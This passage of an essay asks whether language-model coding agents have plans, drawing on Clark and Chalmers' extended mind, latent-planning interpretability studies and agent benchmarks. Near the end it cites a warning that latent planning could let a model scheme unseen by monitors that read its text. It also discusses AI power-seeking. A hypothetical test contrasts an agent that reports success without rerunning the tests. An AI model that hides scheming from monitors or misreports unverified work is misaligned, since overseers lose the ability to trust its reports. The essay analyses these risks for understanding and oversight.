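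Behaviour can also leave an agent's aims unclear. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b had to find its way across a grid to a goal square. One version of the grid contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. Perhaps its plan included the key, or perhaps it moved toward keys without planning to. Arghal and colleagues recommend examining a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour, partly because an agent that keeps failing may lack the ability rather than the goal.

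### An action model in the reader

Another objection is that a plan does need an action model, but the language model contains it. The text "patch, then verify" leaves out that the agent has to locate the faulty code before patching it, and that a patch makes earlier test results out of date. A language model can often supply both facts when it reads the text. Together, the text and the language model might have everything that a planner gets from its operators.

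The sceptic can reply that this knowledge is neither fixed nor open to inspection. An operator stays the same from run to run and anyone can read it, whereas a model's answer about patching may change with the wording of the question or when a company replaces the model. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) describes agents' knowledge of their environments as spread across prompts, model weights, tools and controller code, which makes it hard to inspect or update. Models' knowledge is also uneven. *From Word to World* (2025) reports that language models can predict the results of actions in some text environments after seeing a few examples, but that their scores levelled off in the mid-50s in WebShop, a simulated online shop.

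A test can narrow the disagreement. Suppose a colleague edits `pricing.py` after all the tests have passed. In a separate call, a researcher describes this situation to the model and asks what must be true before anyone can call the repair verified. The researcher then puts the agent in the same situation, with its tools, and watches what it does:

| Model's answer | Agent reruns the tests | Agent reports success without rerunning them |
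|---|---|---|
| "The old results no longer count." | evidence that the agent uses this knowledge | the knowledge is available but did not guide the action |
| "The old results still count." | the action may come from habit | no sign of the knowledge |

One such case proves little, but many would show how often answers and actions match. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) sorts results into the same four groups, then subtracts the share of cases with a wrong answer and a right action from the share with a right answer and a wrong action. On tasks that always required a tool, the difference was 42.58 percentage points for one version of Alibaba's Qwen3 model and 1.96 for a version that reasons before acting. Reasoning seems to help models act in line with their answers, although the difference would also be small if the two kinds of mismatch were equally common.

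*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples in which the model answered correctly but the agent acted wrongly. The agent, also based on gpt-oss-20b, walked into a wall even though the model, when asked separately, correctly reported that the way was blocked. The researchers picked these cases as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common the problem is.

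A larger experiment suggests that it can be common. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) gave agents 50 tasks described in ordinary English and checked every action against hidden PDDL files. The agents could look up the current state and each action's requirements at any time, and a single action with an unmet precondition ended the run. They mostly acted without checking the state, and these unchecked actions ended most of the failed runs. The best agent solved 40% of the solvable tasks, while the best method for writing a whole plan in advance solved 78%. The environment doesn't explain the agent's lower score, because an agent could always have written a whole plan first and then followed it. The four models included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is small and fairly old, and stronger models might check more carefully.

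A model's hidden states can also contain information that its answers don't reflect. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of open models with up to 27 billion parameters on questions about planning problems. A simple classifier was also trained to judge from a model's hidden states whether a proposed answer was valid. Its accuracy averaged 0.66, compared with 0.50 for the models' own judgements.

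In the same study, larger models and longer reasoning improved performance on questions about which actions are possible and what they change, which is the knowledge an action model contains. They made little difference to questions about which states an agent could ever reach. If that pattern continues, the sceptic will find it harder to deny that the reader supplies an action model, even if looking far ahead remains difficult for models.

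### Otto's notebook

If the text supplies the steps and the model supplies the rest, it isn't obvious where the plan is. Andy Clark and David Chalmers discuss a similar puzzle about beliefs in *The extended mind* (1998). In their example, Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he carries everywhere. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she thought about it. A twin of Otto's whose notebook gives the address as 51st Street would walk to 51st Street. Comparing Otto with his twin is much like editing a step in an agent's text to test whether the text controls what the agent does.

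A language model relies on text even more than Otto does, because it retains nothing from one call to the next. Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case convincing, though they consider the last one arguable:

| Otto and his notebook | A coding agent and its plan or memory file |
|---|---|
| He rarely acts without consulting it where it is relevant. | True if the scaffold includes the file in every call. Otherwise the model has to open it. |
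| He can get at the information easily. | True while the file is in the input, though recall gets worse as the context window fills. |
| He automatically endorses what he reads. | Often doubtful. In Oota and colleagues' experiments, agents kept the structure of their own plans in fewer than half of runs. |
| He consciously endorsed the information in the past, and it is there for that reason. | The model may have written the file, but a user or another model may have changed it. Whether a model can consciously endorse anything is disputed. |

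Automatic endorsement is the hardest condition for most plan files to meet. An agent that departs from its plan hasn't necessarily rejected it, since it may have lost track of the plan or found a good reason to change it. Even so, Otto usually acts on what he reads in his notebook, and walks to 53rd Street when he reads that the museum is there.

Clark and Chalmers allow for borderline cases, some of which may have no definite answer. On their account, a to-do list would probably count as part of the agent's plan if the scaffold inserts it every turn and the model nearly always follows it. A plan file that the agent opened only once would be less likely to count.

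"The Extended Mind" also argues from simplicity. Otto's walk could be explained by his belief that the notebook gives the address as 53rd Street, but the paper holds that this adds a pointless step because he always uses the notebook. With a language-model agent, the extra step is often worth keeping. "It wrote the test because it planned to" leaves out that a model received a list and then acted on one of the items. Models don't always do that, so the longer explanation is more useful for finding out what went wrong.

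Using a plan also takes more work from the reader than using an address. *Thinking with external representations* (Kirsh, 2010) describes people turning a sheet of paper to match a set of origami instructions, and cooks keeping their place in a recipe with a finger. These people are connecting text to objects, as Agre and Chapman described. But text persists, and several people can refer to the same part of it. A user can cross out "Fix the comparison" in a plan file, which would not be possible if the plan existed only in a model's internal activity.

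### Plans that nobody wrote down

The sceptic looks for plans in text and programs, but there is some evidence that language models plan internally. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit" without first writing out a plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, explain that an internal feature for "rabbit" (a pattern of activity associated with that word) influenced both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

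Hanna and Ameisen define latent planning as having an internal representation of a later word or concept that causes the model both to produce it and to write suitable text before it. For example, to complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant". Switching off the features for the planned word made Qwen3 models less likely to choose "an" correctly. Only models with at least 14 billion parameters consistently succeeded at such tasks. When writing couplets, the Qwen3 models often identified a rhyme in advance but did not shape the line to lead up to it.

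Predicting a future word from a model's activity doesn't show that the model uses that activity to produce the word. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could predict the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break in the largest models of three families. They then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. This produced the other rhyme in up to 63% of samples in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in any other model. In those models, the rhyme still depended on the last word of the first line.

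Choosing one word in advance is much simpler than planning a software repair. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, studied a case somewhat closer to repair. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B lists of two to four small programming tasks and looked for an internal encoding of the next task. They found one in the output of 122 attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens. Three tokens before the code for a task began, they could turn this encoding into a description that matched the code over 90% of the time. When they inserted an encoding from a Python program into a C++ program, the model usually wrote the same operation in C++.

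The model doesn't seem to carry this encoding forward as it writes. When the researchers changed what a larger set of heads read from the task description, the model switched to a different task in about 94% of cases. They propose that the model keeps rereading the description, comparing it with the code written so far and working out what remains. This counts as having a goal on theories that let an agent look up its goal or plan whenever it needs to, but not on theories that require a goal to be a single state that lasts until the agent achieves it.

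In this experiment, neither the text nor the model alone serves as the plan, because the description holds the whole list of tasks and the model's activity picks out the next one. However, the researchers supplied the list, and each task took only a short stretch of code. The experiment doesn't show that a model uses its own plan file in the same way.

A model can also reach a decision long before the decision appears in its text. Okcu and colleagues interrupted their agent's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move. They could identify where the text committed to a move in 753 decisions. In all but one, the forced choice had already settled on the final answer before that point, typically 523 tokens earlier. But when the researchers substituted reasoning from a different decision, the forced choice tended to follow the substituted reasoning. The reasoning can therefore help produce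 a choice well before the text states it.

### Classical planners fall short too

Someone who accepts the sceptic's definition might still reject the conclusion as too absolute, because some of the criteria come in degrees. An agent may respond to an edited step in nearly every run, in half of them, or in none. Carlsmith likewise treats similarity to human planning as a spectrum.

Classical planners don't meet every criterion either. Fast Downward fails the control criterion without an executor. If failing that criterion means a to-do list isn't a represented plan, then Fast Downward's output isn't one either, even though it is a very clear example of a plan. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues avoid this problem by separating offline planning, which produces a complete plan before acting, from planning by acting, which mixes planning with observation and action. A system can be good at one kind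 of planning and bad at the other.

The sceptic can fairly reply that adding PLANEX to a classical planner gives a system in which code meets all the criteria, while adding more reminders and status fields to a to-do list doesn't give the program an action model. This difference affects what the program can guarantee, but not whether the agent as a whole has a plan. The argument therefore supports the narrower conclusion that in most coding agents, the program holds only part of a plan and the rest depends on the model. How much the model supplies can change whenever a developer switches models.

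### Predicting an agent from its plan

Whether the text is the agent's plan matters most to people who read it to predict what the agent will do. Suppose a user wants to let an agent fix the discount bug unsupervised, and its plan is to write a test, fix the comparison and run all the tests. If a program enforces the plan, the user can rely on the order of the steps. If the plan is only advisory, earlier runs with the same model and scaffold are better evidence of what the agent will do than the plan's wording. The next step is easier to predict than the tenth, since agents follow long plans less often than short ones.

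According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), the way an agent represents its plans determines which formal verification methods apply. Current verifiers can handle plans of about 5 to 30 actions in restricted environments, but not plans of 50 to 500 or more actions in open-ended work such as software engineering.

Drawing conclusions from what a plan leaves out is riskier. The repair plan doesn't mention emailing customers about the pricing error, but an agent with an email tool might still do so, because the plan may be incomplete or the agent may decide later to send the email. Hanna and Ameisen also warn that latent planning could let a model scheme without alerting anyone who monitors its text. Their experiments found planning only over short stretches of text, which is not evidence of hidden schemes in current agents. Still, a user who needs to be sure that no email goes out should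 remove the email tool rather than rely on the plan.

The same caution applies to arguments about power-seeking. In a later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith adds the condition that an AI must behave coherently enough to carry out the plan it has chosen. People often fail this condition, for example when they resolve to go to the gym every day and then don't. If an agent often abandons its written plans, that suggests it fails the condition too, and so is less of a threat, only if those plans are what guide it. An agent could ignore its to-do list and still pursue the same goal throughout.
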